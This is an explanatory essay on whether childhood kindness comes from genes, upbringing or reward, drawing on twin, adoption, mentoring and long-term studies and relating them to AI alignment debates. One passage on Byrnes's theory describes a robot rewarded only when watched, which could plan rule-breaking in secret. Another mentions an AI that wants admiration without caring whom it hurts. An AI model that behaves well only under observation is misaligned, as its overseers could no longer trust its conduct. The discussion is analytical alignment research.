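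A twin study can't detect the effect of an upbringing that all its families share. Children in Portugal speak Portuguese because the people around them do, but a twin study conducted only in Portugal would find no differences in language for upbringing to explain. If the researchers added families from Poland, shared environment would account for nearly all the variation in language. Something similar may be true of kindness. The Whitings found large differences in helpfulness between children of different cultures, and no twin study within one of those communities could have detected the cause.

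Differences in reinforcement can also end up in the other two categories. Suppose a mother praises both her twins equally, but the praise affects only one of them, because he was praised in front of a friend he admired. That counts as non-shared environment. Or suppose one twin has a naturally sunny temperament, so adults smile at her more, which makes her kinder. The formulas count this effect as heritability, even though it came through reinforcement, because her identical twin would get the same smiles.

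There is some evidence that children's genes affect how their parents treat them. *The Longitudinal Israeli Study of Twins (LIST) Reaches Adolescence* (Vertsberger, Abramson and Knafo-Noam, 2019) reports that boys with a certain variant of a gene involved in serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, differed from other boys in self-control, and that their self-control predicted how warmly their mothers treated them. Findings about single genes have often failed to replicate, so the role of this particular gene is less certain than the general point that children's genes affect how they are parented.

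In the same Israeli project, however, twins aged six and a half tended to match each other's behaviour when they had chances to be kind to each other, and this was as true of non-identical twins as of identical ones. Vertsberger and colleagues suggest that the children were returning each other's favours. If so, how kindly a child behaves depends partly on how another child has treated him, which is a kind of reinforcement that parents don't control.

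Studying adopted children helps separate the effects of parenting from those of genes, because adoptive parents don't pass their genes to the children they raise. *Examination of promotive and protective effects on early adolescent prosocial behavior* followed both adopted children and children living with their biological parents, and found that those with warmer parents at age seven were more prosocial at eleven. Shared genes could explain part of this link in the biological families, and in either kind of family, a child who is easy to love may make the parents warmer.

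Experiments avoid these problems by changing the reinforcement itself, as Dahl and colleagues did when they encouraged and praised infants for helping. Twin studies can't replace such experiments, but they do show that ordinary differences between homes in one country, such as whether parents are somewhat stricter or praise more, have little effect on how kind siblings seem by age seven. Slightly better praise therefore probably won't make a child much kinder.

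### Miller's objection to shard theory

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory in 2022. Pope and Turner had written that most brain circuits start out more or less random and learn from scratch, guided by crude inborn reward circuitry. Miller called this a relatively blank-slate view of human values and argued that behaviour genetics contradicts it. Twin studies find that even abstract political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, while the family home usually explains much less of the variation between people.

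Miller emphasized how heritability changes with age. If genes only set up a reward system before birth and learning then took over, he reasoned, heritability should fall as children gain experience. But it often rises. The heritability of intelligence goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and Miller cited Knafo and Plomin's study for a similar trend in prosocial behaviour. He also pointed to brain scans showing genetic influence on the structure of the whole cortex, including the parts that Pope and Turner thought started out mostly random.

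Byrnes replied that rising heritability is what he would expect if genes act through the reward system. He imagined a woman called Alice whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. As a sheltered child she never meets such ideas, so she isn't authoritarian. By adulthood she has read more and met more people, so she has probably come across the ideas and liked them. Kindness could develop the same way. A boy who gets unusual pleasure from other people's relief may not look unusual at two, when his parents arrange his whole day, but by seven he has had thousands of chances to find out what he enjoys.

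On this view, genes can have their effect through childhood experience. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, a 2025 post, Byrnes suggests that people keep trying out different behaviors well into adulthood and repeat those that feel good. Nice people are sometimes mean, but they don't keep it up if being mean doesn't appeal to them. He also accepts that the reward system changes with age, for example at puberty, and that genes lay out the large-scale wiring of the cortex, but he thinks the cortex has to learn the detail.

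Pope said he was surprised to be read as a blank-slate theorist. He guessed that genes explain roughly half of the variation in values, and said shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular figure. This answers Miller's charge, but it also means twin studies can't do much to confirm the theory.

Miller's evidence makes it harder to call the inborn reward system crude. If genetic differences explain a third or more of the variation in how much people care about others, and they work mainly through reward, then the reward system must respond to other people in some detail, and not just to things like sugar. Byrnes also thinks the circuitry is intricate in its own way. He estimates that describing it would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult has learned to want.

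### When ordinary upbringing fails

Children who don't respond to upbringing in the usual way can help show what upbringing depends on. Some children show little guilt, have shallow emotions and seem unmoved by other people's distress, which psychologists call callous-unemotional traits. Essi Viding and colleagues studied these traits in 2005 in seven-year-olds from the same British twin project that Knafo and Plomin used. They estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between children whom teachers rated as extremely callous and other children, and they found no significant effect of shared environment.

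These children also seem to learn differently from discipline. David Hawes and Mark Dadds trained the parents of 56 boys with serious behaviour problems, and reported in 2005 that boys with callous-unemotional traits responded less to time-outs than the others, but about as well to the programme's reward-based part. Hoffman's kind of correction might be even harder to use with such a boy, since "He's crying because his knee hurts" gives a child a reason to feel bad only if he cares that the other boy is hurt.

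Upbringing also affects callousness. In a 2016 study of 561 adoptive families, Luke Hyde and colleagues found that toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous on average, despite having little or no contact with those mothers. This inherited risk had less effect when the adoptive mother gave a lot of positive reinforcement, such as praise. It is hard to tell whether praise instilled kindness or released kindness that was already there, because it mattered most for the children whose genes seemed to put them at risk.

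Extreme deprivation shows the effect of upbringing more plainly. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project was a randomised trial that assigned half of 136 young children living in Romanian institutions to foster care. When Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues assessed the children at about twelve, those who had started life in institutions had more callous-unemotional traits than children who had never lived in one. Among boys, those who had gone to foster families had fewer such traits than those assigned to the usual care. Few twin studies include homes as bad as those institutions, so their low estimates of the effect of shared environment don't apply to a range of upbringing that includes such deprivation.

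Children who suffer brain damage but grow up in good homes provide the opposite case. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, before they were 16 months old. One, a woman of 20, was injured at 15 months when a car ran over her. The other, a man of 23, had a tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable middle-class homes with educated parents, and their siblings turned out well. Both had normal intelligence, but they lied and stole, showed little remorse, neglected their own children and did not improve with punishment or treatment.

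People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but they can still explain what is right and why. The two patients injured as infants instead reasoned about moral problems mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as young children do. So an intact prefrontal cortex appears to be needed both to learn moral rules in childhood and to act on them afterwards. People injured later kept the sound moral judgement they had learned as children, but it no longer controlled their behaviour.

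There were only two patients, and the damage affected more than their kindness. Both did badly on a gambling task, where they kept choosing cards that brought quick wins but larger losses later. Perhaps they couldn't learn to be considerate because they were bad at learning from consequences of any kind. Even so, their cases show that a good home and normal intelligence are not enough to make someone considerate.

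### Levers and machinery

Yudkowsky made a general argument of this kind in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The name comes from a story about a television show in which a captain boards an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pulls out the lever that turns this power on and takes it back to his own ship. This works in the show, but in reality the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to.

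Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise an AI like a child, with kind but occasionally strict parents, overlook the machinery in a child's brain that makes upbringing work. Parents notice upbringing because it varies and they can change it, but they don't notice the machinery because every child they have met has it. He compares this to an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but the animal needs genes for growing the fur and more genes for detecting the cold. Upbringing likewise depends on the brain that receives it, so sending a lizard to college would not educate it.

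Children don't always copy their surroundings, either. Yudkowsky gives the example of creole languages. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages without a proper grammar develop a language that has one. Similarly, a child might respond to kindness with kindness but to unlimited indulgence by becoming spoiled, and on his account evolved machinery determines which response each treatment produces.

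Parts of the essay are about a kind of AI that programmers would write line by line. He argued that, for such an AI, writing niceness in directly would be easier than writing a mind that becomes nice when treated well. Developers instead train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. But the essay's main point, which he and Soares made again in 2025 with their example of an AI in a kindergarten, does not depend on how an AI is made.

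Soares suggests, more specifically, that people may model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves. Imagining someone else's pain would then easily trigger something like one's own, because both are represented in the same format, and this could be where empathy comes from. An AI might represent people differently from itself and have nothing that functions like pain. It could then learn from rewards for considerate behaviour without developing empathy.

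He adds that human kindness can vary in many ways. People differ in how much of someone else's aims they adopt, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice, but only within a human range. A mind that differed from ours in all these details might not be what we would call nice. Also, kindness helped our ancestors partly by winning them allies, and there are other ways to do that, such as having a reputation for honesty.

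Soares offers the account of empathy as an example, not established fact. He thinks if it's wrong, some other detail of the human brain will turn out to matter instead. That seems likely, but it doesn't tell us how many details matter, and different designs can have the same result, as the wings of birds and aeroplanes do. His argument gives a good reason not to assume that reward will have the same result in a different mind, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail.

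### Approval Reward

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes a possible mechanism, a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem (two old parts of the brain) that turns other people's feelings into reward. One product of this circuit is Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant when a friend is happy and unpleasant when she suffers. Another is Approval Reward, which responds to how other people seem to feel about oneself. Towards people we see as enemies, the same circuit produces Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward instead.

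Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Suppose the girl hands over a biscuit and her mother looks at her and smiles. The girl's brain registers that her mother is pleased with her and produces a reward. The size of the reward depends on whether she sees her mother as a friend or an enemy, and on how much physiological arousal the moment causes. Eye contact increases that arousal, which is one reason embarrassed people look away.

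Unlike an ordinary reward, this one also comes, more faintly, when the girl merely imagines her mother being pleased, because the brain generalises. She can imagine this instantly and without effort, so Byrnes thinks people get into the habit of briefly imagining how others see them, perhaps 10,000 times a day and mostly without noticing. He thinks this is what pride is. It could also explain why people keep to rules when they are alone. A person may feel bad about cheating even when they know nobody will find out, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider in it may feel anxious even when they know the spider can't get out.

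In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes thinks a robot would turn out differently from a person if its owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever he saw it following the rules. The button depends on what the owner sees, so the robot gets no reward for imagining his approval and no immediate penalty for planning to break the rules in secret. A person's reward system responds to her thoughts, so such a plan can start to feel bad while she is still forming it.

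Under Pope and Turner's theory, if the robot doesn't know about the button and is thinking about the rules when the reward arrives, credit assignment might instead teach it to value the rules themselves, just as the baby comes to want juice. Byrnes's prediction seems more likely to hold once the robot has had time to discover that it isn't rewarded for obeying when no one is watching. Toy cubes, a rough human equivalent of the button, made Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers less helpful, but praise did not. This fits Byrnes's account, though one experiment with small groups is weak evidence for a theory of the brain.

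The theory has little direct evidence so far. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified the groups of cells that would distinguish friends from enemies. He also suggests that sociopaths have unusually low physical arousal, which would weaken all the circuit's rewards without affecting hunger and other drives. That would fit what we know of callous children, and Anderson and colleagues did find that their two patients lacked normal bodily reactions before making a risky choice. But those patients had damage in the prefrontal cortex, and the circuit Byrnes describes is elsewhere, so the cases don't test his theory directly.

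Approval Reward doesn't guarantee kindness either. It makes people want the traits their friends and idols admire, which might be honesty, ruthlessness or skill at skateboarding. Byrnes notes that thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, which might be partly why the family home explains so little in twin studies. He also attributes flattery and credit-seeking to Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward is the more likely source of concern for others for their own sake. The two-year-olds who relaxed once somebody had been helped, no matter who helped, seem to have responded to that person's relief rather than to approval.

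Other researchers doubt that so much is inborn. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes challenges the common view that people genetically inherit mental mechanisms specialised for social rules. She thinks we genetically inherit general learning mechanisms, many of which other animals also have, and that children develop the specialised ones by interacting with other people. If she is right, a learner might need fewer inborn specialised mechanisms than Byrnes thinks, but it would need to grow up among people who follow rules, enforce them and talk about them.

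### Whether the machinery can be built

Shard theorists accept that a child's upbringing works only because of how her brain is built, and they see this as a reason to study the brain. In his exchange with Miller, Pope argued that genes are limited in much the same way as developers. A brain has to learn concepts such as friend and suffering, so genes can't specify in advance where a particular brain will store them, and therefore can't simply wire a reward to them. Yet most people come to care about their friends and dislike suffering. Pope wanted to know how genes bring this about, and whether developers could adapt similar methods.

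Turner described three possibilities. The first is that the genome can attach a feeling directly to an abstract idea such as death, in which case developers would badly want to know how. The second is that it can't, and people's concern about abstract things comes from simpler rewards plus learning, which developers could also imitate. The third is that the genome can do it, but only by means that developers will never have, which would make the human case much less useful to them. Turner thought the second was most likely. Miller thought this gave too much weight to our ignorance. He pointed out that genes build fingers even though nobody can say exactly how.

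Yudkowsky's own story allows for this research. In *Detached Lever Fallacy* he says that someone could go aboard the alien ship, study the machinery and perhaps understand it one day, but he rejects taking the lever alone. Byrnes has been attempting this kind of study since at least 2022, and hopes it will show whether something like human social rewards would be good to put into an AI. He doesn't think anyone knows how to do that yet.

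Yudkowsky and Byrnes disagree mostly about how much of the machinery a builder would have to reproduce. In their published exchange, the blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky about finding out which features of a mind and its training lead it to internalise a lesson. Yudkowsky answered that many things would go wrong at once, and that even if three of them happened to go exactly as they do in ordinary children, that wouldn't be enough. Byrnes's theory is more encouraging, because a single small circuit would account for compassion, pride and much of rule-following. He admits that there was no reason to expect anything so neat, and that the brain could just as well have used seven circuits. If it did, copying only one of them might produce a mind that wants to be admired and doesn't care who gets hurt.

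## How long childhood kindness lasts

Suppose the girl with the biscuits has an inborn capacity for kindness and a mother who nurtures it well, so that at four she shares gladly. She could still be kind at thirty in two senses. She might share as much as she did at four, or she might still share more than most people her age. Psychologists study the first by measuring average change, meaning how much children as a group help and share at different ages. They study the second by measuring rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep their position relative to others over time, usually expressed as a correlation.

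Children's average kindness can change independently of how they rank against each other. If every child in a class became half as generous, the ranking would stay the same, and the correlation between the old scores and the new ones would be perfect. So a high correlation does not show that any child stayed kind, and the correlation can be low even when the whole class has become more generous, if the children have changed places in the ranking.

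### From toddlers to teenagers

Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, studied 151 Israeli children at 18 months and again at three years. In one test, a researcher gave the child a full bowl of snacks, found that the bag was empty, and looked sadly at her own bowl. At 18 months 37% of the children gave her something, and at three years 72% did. Comforting rose from 41% to 65%. Simple helping, such as picking up a dropped pen, stayed at around three-quarters.

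Children's rankings relative to one another were much less stable. The correlation between children's scores at the two ages was only 0.15 for simple helping, and between 0.22 and 0.24 for comforting and sharing. Some of this instability is noise, since a child who keeps her snacks one afternoon may simply be hungry.

Early scores may also measure something besides kindness. Hay, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, followed firstborn children in Wales from infancy to age seven and found some continuity in both kindness and aggression. But when the researchers held birthday parties for toddlers who didn't know each other, those who shared and helped more also tended to be more aggressive. Apparently some of them interacted more with other children, both kindly and aggressively. According to people who knew the children well, kindness and aggression only began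 to diverge by about age three.

Differences in kindness between children are more stable at school age. *Links between self-regulation patterns and prosocial behavior trajectories* (Ritgens, Bondü and Warschburger, 2024) used data on 1,657 German children aged six to eleven at the start. Parents answered five questions about how readily their child shared, helped and so on, then answered them again about nine months and nearly three years later. The first and second ratings correlated at 0.59, and the first and last at 0.51.

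Five short questions make a rough measure, which lowers the correlation. The usual correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two ratings' reliabilities (here 0.64 and 0.69), which would raise it from 0.51 to about 0.76. But if a mother's general impression of her son colours her answers, that raises the correlation, and the corrected figure partly reflects her steady opinion of him rather than his own stability.

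Ritgens and colleagues also used a statistical model to group the children by how their scores changed: 62% stayed high, 9% stayed low, 20% rose and 10% fell. These groups depend partly on how many the researchers allow. With three groups instead of four, the model sorted the same children into low, medium and high groups, and none clearly rose or fell. *Co-occurring Trajectories of Direct Aggression and Prosocial Behaviors in Childhood* reports that earlier studies also found low, moderate and high groups most consistently. The 10% figure is therefore not an exact measure of how many children turn unkind.

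Whether average kindness rises or falls during adolescence depends on the type of kindness. *Prosociality from early adolescence to young adulthood* describes some evidence of a gradual decline during the teenage years, with a possible recovery at the end. *A Longitudinal Study of Multidimensional Prosocial Behavior During Adolescence* found that the measures closest to a personality trait stayed level, while kindness to friends and giving to charity increased. "Public" helping, meaning helping in front of an audience, declined. This is mild evidence against the worry that children only learn to be kind when somebody is watching.

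### Thirty-two preschoolers

Nancy Eisenberg's group followed children for much longer. Observers watched 32 children in preschool at age four or five, and the researchers tested or questioned them ten more times, up to age 23 or 24 (Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues, 1999, *Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions*).

The observers had watched each child for at least 70 two-minute periods and noted whenever she gave up something she had or helped another child with a task, and whether she did it spontaneously or because another child had asked. In some later tests, being kind meant giving up money or time. At about ten, for example, the children earned eight nickels, saw a poster of poor children, and stayed alone in the room with a collection can. As teenagers, they could take home extra questionnaires, fill them in and post them back as a favour.

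Only spontaneous sharing predicted much. Children who had often shared without being asked tended to give more nickels and, at 17 or 18, were more likely to do the favour. They described themselves as more sympathetic from adolescence into their early twenties, and their friends agreed. Spontaneous helping and sharing on request predicted no more than chance. Eisenberg and colleagues think this is because helping in a preschool usually requires no sacrifice from the child, and a child who shares on request may just be unassertive. Kochanska's research on tidying up is consistent with this, since the children who needed prompting were no better at keeping rules when alone.

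The researchers then asked why the sharers' kindness had lasted. In their analysis, early sharing predicted sympathy in the teenage years, and that sympathy partly accounted for the link between early sharing and how kindly people said they behaved as adults. They found no sign of the reverse, in which a habit of helping leads to later sympathy. This fits Byrnes's idea of an inborn Sympathy Reward, which would keep working after the children left their preschool teachers. It would also fit a learned concern for other people, if children had acquired it by age four.

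But the sample had only 32 people. At that size, a correlation has to be about 0.35 or more to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and several of Eisenberg's fell just short. An observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.06 to 0.66. The children also came from only three classes and had well-educated parents, and they may have been more helpful than average, since they kept taking part for nearly twenty years. Friends in adulthood saw the early sharers as more sympathetic, but usually did not rate them as more considerate or responsible.

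### What a correlation means for one child

Correlations are hard to picture, but there is a simple way to turn one into a chance. If scores in childhood and adulthood follow normal distributions (the bell curve) and correlate at r, then the chance that a child above the median becomes an adult above the median is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. For r = 0.4 this gives about 63%. If kindness had no stability at all it would be 50%, so knowing that a child is in the kinder half of her class improves a guess about her adult self by 13 percentage points. Thirty-seven in a hundred such children would end up in the less kind half.

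The formula comes from some geometry. Let X be a person's childhood score and Y the adult score, each in standard deviations from the average (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Then

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z stands for everything that affects the adult score and has nothing to do with the childhood score. Now plot each person as a point, with X running across and Z running up. The points form a round cloud with equal numbers in every direction. The kinder children fill the right half of the cloud. The kinder adults also fill half of it, but that half is tilted by the angle whose cosine is r. For r = 0.4 the tilt is about 66 degrees, so the halves overlap across 114 of the right half's 180 degrees, which is 63%.

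| Time between measurements | Measure | Correlation | Chance of staying in the upper half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months, from age one and a half | Tests of helping, comforting and sharing | 0.15–0.24 | 55–58% | Paz and colleagues |
| Nine months, from about age eight | Parents' ratings | 0.59 | 70% | Ritgens and colleagues |
| Nearly three years, from about age eight | Parents' ratings | 0.51 | 67% | Ritgens and colleagues |

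The chances for the toddlers are approximate, because their scores had only a few possible values and so could not form a bell curve. Even by the parents' ratings, a third of the kinder children are in the lower half within three years. A kind child is more likely than not to remain kinder than average, but many do not, and a parent who notices those children could easily conclude that childhood kindness does not predict later kindness.

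### Why stability is not enough

Stable kindness is also weak evidence about the effects of upbringing. A woman who was generous at four and is still generous at thirty has the same genes she had then, and twin studies suggest that genes account for a good part of the differences in kindness between people. Her surroundings may not have changed much either. If she still lives near her mother and sees the same friends, they may still be rewarding her for sharing, and her kindness might fade if they stopped.

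Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Richard Koestner, Carol Franz and Joel Weinberger in which the way parents raised their five-year-olds predicted how much empathy the children had at 31. But the genes that parents and children share could explain this link too.

Researchers could learn more by changing the surroundings of some randomly chosen children for a while, then comparing them with the other children some time after the change ends. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in genes and family background, so a later difference between them probably comes from the change.

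### A year with a mentor

Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) did this in Bonn and Cologne in *The Formation of Prosociality*. They recruited 590 families with children aged about seven to nine. Each family had a low income, had no parent who had qualified for university, or was headed by a single parent. The researchers picked 212 families at random and offered the child a mentor. The other 378 served as controls.

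The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, from a charity called Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"). Each spent about one afternoon a week with a child. They might visit a zoo, cook, go ice skating or just talk. The programme did not teach morality as a subject. On average, a pair met 23 times over nine months, for about 92 hours in all, and the programme cost around €1,000 per child.

Kosse and colleagues measured kindness in three ways and combined the results. The children divided "stars", which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and children they would never meet, and the researchers delivered toys to those other children. The children being studied also said how much they trusted other people, and their mothers rated how considerate and helpful they were. The interviewers did not know which children had been offered a mentor, and the mentors did not know what the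 researchers were measuring, so they could not coach the children.

After the year, the children in the mentor group scored 27.3% of a standard deviation higher than the controls. If we picked one child at random from each group, the child from the mentor group would have the higher score about 58% of the time. The mentor group includes every child who was offered a mentor, though about a quarter never had one, mostly because mentors were scarce or plans changed. For children who did have one, the researchers estimate a gain of about 40% of a standard deviation.

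Two years after the programme ended, the mentored children were still kinder than the control children by 21.7% of a standard deviation. Children in both groups had also become kinder just by getting older, with an average gain across the study of 43.8% of a standard deviation.

The combined score measures more than kindness because it includes trust in strangers, which is a belief about them that a selfish child could also hold. Taken separately, sharing and trust both improved, but the mothers' ratings improved too little to rule out chance. Kosse and colleagues suspect that parents' reports are too imprecise. The children may also have become more generous when sharing stars than in daily life.

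The trial also doesn't isolate reinforcement. A mentor may praise a child for sharing, but the child also sees an adult giving up free afternoons to be with him. Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40% of the effect to time with a kinder adult. The mentors scored more than a standard deviation higher on kindness than the mothers in these families, and children whose own mothers scored low gained most. The researchers attribute another 20% to more conversation, games and other shared activities, which give a child more feedback on how he treats people. The remaining 40% is unexplained.

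These percentages are less secure than the main result. A lottery decided who was offered a mentor but not how kind the mentor was, and kinder mentors may have differed in other ways. Another finding does support the idea that the children were copying their mentors. Mentors and mothers hardly differed in patience or willingness to take risks, and the programme had no effect on either trait in the children. Byrnes's Approval Reward would also predict copying, because a nine-year-old who admires a student of 22 should want to be like her.

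The reason the gain lasted is less clear. The mentors had left, so their approval could no longer reward the children, except perhaps when the children imagined it. Shard theorists would expect a child who has come to care about others to keep acting on that value and to seek out friends who share it. But a child who has started sharing may also find that classmates share with him, as the Israeli twins seemed to return each other's favours. In that case new reinforcement has replaced the old, and the trial shows that kindness can last after the mentor leaves, but not that it can last without any reward.

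### When the teaching happens

In economics and neuroscience, a sensitive period for a skill is a stage of life when the same teaching has an unusually strong effect. Kosse and colleagues called the primary school years a sensitive period for kindness, but they had tried their programme at only one age, so they couldn't know whether it would have worked as well at four or fourteen.

In *The Right Timing Matters*, Breitkopf, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in Bangladesh. Children in 69 primary schools had a half-hour lesson each week for 28 weeks on managing emotions, getting on with others and acting responsibly. Another 66 schools served as controls. The researchers assessed over 3,200 children in grades 2 to 5, aged roughly seven to eleven. Because every grade took the same course at the same time, they could compare its effects at different ages.

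The course raised kindness by 8.3% of a standard deviation overall. The effect was 11% to 12% in grades 2, 4 and 5 but was not significant in grade 3, probably because the groups in that grade happened to differ before the course began. Self-control improved by 19.5% of a standard deviation in grade 2 and by less than 5% in grades 4 and 5, so the youngest children seem to have been in a sensitive period for self-control but not for kindness.

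If a weekly lesson can make an eleven-year-old kinder as easily as a seven-year-old, then kindness can still change at eleven. Children who start late can still learn it, but bad company might also undo it as easily as lessons improve it. The study covered only children aged seven to eleven, so it doesn't rule out a sensitive period in the first years of life, when most children start to help and share.

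### Programmes followed into adulthood

The German and Bangladeshi trials measured kindness, at least in part. Trials that follow children into adulthood would be better evidence on whether the girl is still kind at thirty, but the best-known ones measured fairness or conduct instead.

The Abecedarian Project, in North Carolina, enrolled 111 babies from poor families between 1972 and 1977. About half received full-day care, five days a week, until they started school. The care used educational games to develop language, thinking and control of emotions, and there was a teacher for every three infants. For *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* (2018), Luo, Hétu and colleagues invited the participants back at ages 39 to 45 to play games for money, and 78 came.

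In one of these, the ultimatum game, another player proposes how to split $20. If the participant rejects the offer, both get nothing. Most people reject some offers that are unfair to them. The adults who had been in the programme also rejected 43.4% of the offers that favoured them over the other player, while the control group rejected 4.5%.

Care in infancy might still affect how people divide money forty years later. But turning down a generous offer is better evidence of a strong attachment to equal shares than of kindness, because the person who made the offer also loses everything. In a second game, participants could send money to a partner, who received three times as much and could send some back, and the groups sent about the same amounts. The finding about generous offers also rests on only 40 people, 25 from the programme and 15 controls, because the rest saw few offers in their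 own favour. And the programme had changed much else in participants' lives, including how many finished school, though Luo and colleagues found no link between education and the way people played.

A preschool experiment in Chicago Heights gave a similar result over a shorter time. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues compared children randomly given places with children who were not, and found that preschool made them more egalitarian at seven or eight. Again, this concerns what children think is fair, and a child may insist on equal shares because she cares about whoever has less or because she can't bear anyone else to have more.

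Fast Track, a programme in the United States, worked for ten years with young children who were already aggressive or disruptive, and with their parents and schools. At age 25, those in the programme had committed fewer crimes, had fewer problems with drugs and mental health, and were happier than the controls. McCabe, Godwin and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Track Intervention Effects and Mechanisms of Action Through Established Adulthood*, compared 445 participants with 446 controls at age 31 and found no significant overall differences.

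The study did find an indirect effect. The programme had improved children's social skills, and those with better skills went on to have fewer problems and better health. But an indirect benefit matters little if the group as a whole ends up no better off. The children whose social skills improved most may also have been those whose lives were going to improve anyway. And none of these outcomes measures kindness, since a person can stay out of prison and still treat others coldly.

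The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study is the main warning against assuming that a friendly adult always does good. It began in Massachusetts in 1939 with 506 boys in matched pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got help. Counsellors visited the boys' homes for about five years, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent many of the boys to summer camp. Joan McCord traced the men three decades later and reported in 1978 that those who had been helped were more likely to have committed more than one crime, to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and to have died young. Most of those who answered her questions still said the programme had helped them.

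McCord and others later found that the harm was concentrated among boys who had gone to the camps more than once. One explanation is that the boys there rewarded each other with laughter and admiration for talking about breaking rules. If so, reinforcement worked very well, but it came from the other boys rather than the counsellors. The German programme avoided this danger by pairing each child with one mentor, but its results cover only two years after it ended, compared with McCord's thirty. Her study shows that people can remember a programme fondly and still be worse off for it, but she measured crime and health, so it doesn't show that the men became less kind.

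### Fade-out

Most gains from childhood programmes shrink once the programmes end, which researchers call fade-out. In *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025) pooled randomised trials of 29 programmes that had measured children's skills when the programme ended and how they fared as adults. The programmes included home visits by nurses, help with reading, and lessons on avoiding drugs. The effects on skills shrank considerably within two years. Effects in adulthood averaged about 4% of a standard deviation, so a participant would do better than a control about 51% of the time.

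Hart and colleagues also point out that gains from a programme often fade much faster than correlations would lead one to expect. A skill may correlate at 0.5 with itself two years later partly because causes such as genes, parents and neighbourhoods keep acting on the child. A programme can raise her score without changing any of these, and once it ends they may pull her score back to where it would have been. Less than half of the gain may therefore remain after two years, despite the correlation of 0.5.

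This makes the correlations for kindness less reassuring than they look. If a kind child of eight is still fairly kind at eleven, that may be because the same home keeps making her kind. A boost from outside the home may not last as well.

However, most of the programmes that Hart and colleagues studied did not aim to make children kinder, and kindness may fade differently. A reading programme's advantage can disappear because other children learn to read too, but schools don't bring every child to the same standard of generosity. The German trial is more encouraging than the average, because about four-fifths of the gain remained after two years. The German parents' ratings had a correlation of 0.51 over nearly three years, and if we use that as a guide, we would expect only about half of the gain to remain.

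Still, only about 400 of the children who had been offered a mentor or served as controls took part in that last round of interviews, so the estimate of 21.7% could easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. This means the true gain may not have faded at all or may have almost disappeared.

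## Whether kindness changes as intelligence grows

The children in the German mentoring trial became kinder as they got older, whether or not they had a mentor. Their reasoning also improved greatly over the same years, but so much else changes as children grow up that this doesn't establish that better reasoning made them kinder. Researchers have therefore compared adults of the same age who differ in intelligence, as well as following how moral thinking develops over a person's life.

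### Kohlberg's stages

In the 1950s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg told 72 Chicago boys, aged 10, 13 and 16, a story about a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A local druggist sells a drug that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can borrow only half the price, and the druggist won't lower it or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done it, but he was interested in their reasons, not their verdicts. He sorted these reasons into six stages, which Crain (1985) describes in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*.

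| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical view of Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests and making fair deals | He should steal it, because his wife might return the favour |
| 3 | Having good motives and being a good person | He was a good man for wanting to save her |
| 4 | Keeping the law so that society can function | He meant well, but there would be chaos if everybody did this |
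| 5 | Protecting the basic rights that a good society needs | Her life matters more than property |
| 6 | Following principles that are fair from everyone's position | Even the druggist would agree if he might have been the wife |

The mother in the biscuit example gave her daughter a stage 2 reason when she said that her brother would share next time. "Everybody likes people who share" is closer to stage 3. If Kohlberg was right, children normally rely on reasons like these for some years and then find better ones. The daughter could therefore see through her mother's reasons and still have a reason to share.

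Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues reported in 1983 on 58 of the boys, whom they had interviewed every three or four years for 20 years. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Moral Judgment*, the boys reasoned mostly at stages 1 and 2 when they were ten, and mostly at stage 3 from about 14. Stage 4 became dominant only in their twenties and thirties, and few had reached stage 5 by 36. The researchers used seven boys to develop the scoring and the other 51 to test it. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and only about 6% showed signs of going backwards.

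This result is so tidy partly because Kohlberg had changed the scoring. In earlier studies some teenagers had seemed to skip stages or go backwards, and he responded by writing a new manual that put more weight on how people reasoned and less on what they concluded. He also stopped scoring stage 6, because hardly anybody reasoned that way consistently. These changes make the result less impressive as support for his theory. Still, Crain reports that four other long-term studies found much the same, with at most 15% of people going backwards.

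Kohlberg thought that children work out the stages for themselves, often because someone in an argument has raised an objection they can't answer. He did not think that adults teach the stages or that genes produce them. On this view, a child's moral thinking improves because she thinks harder, and reward has little to do with it. James Rest found some support for this when he gave teenagers arguments from different stages. They understood the arguments from below their own stage but disliked them, and they preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, even when they didn't fully understand it.

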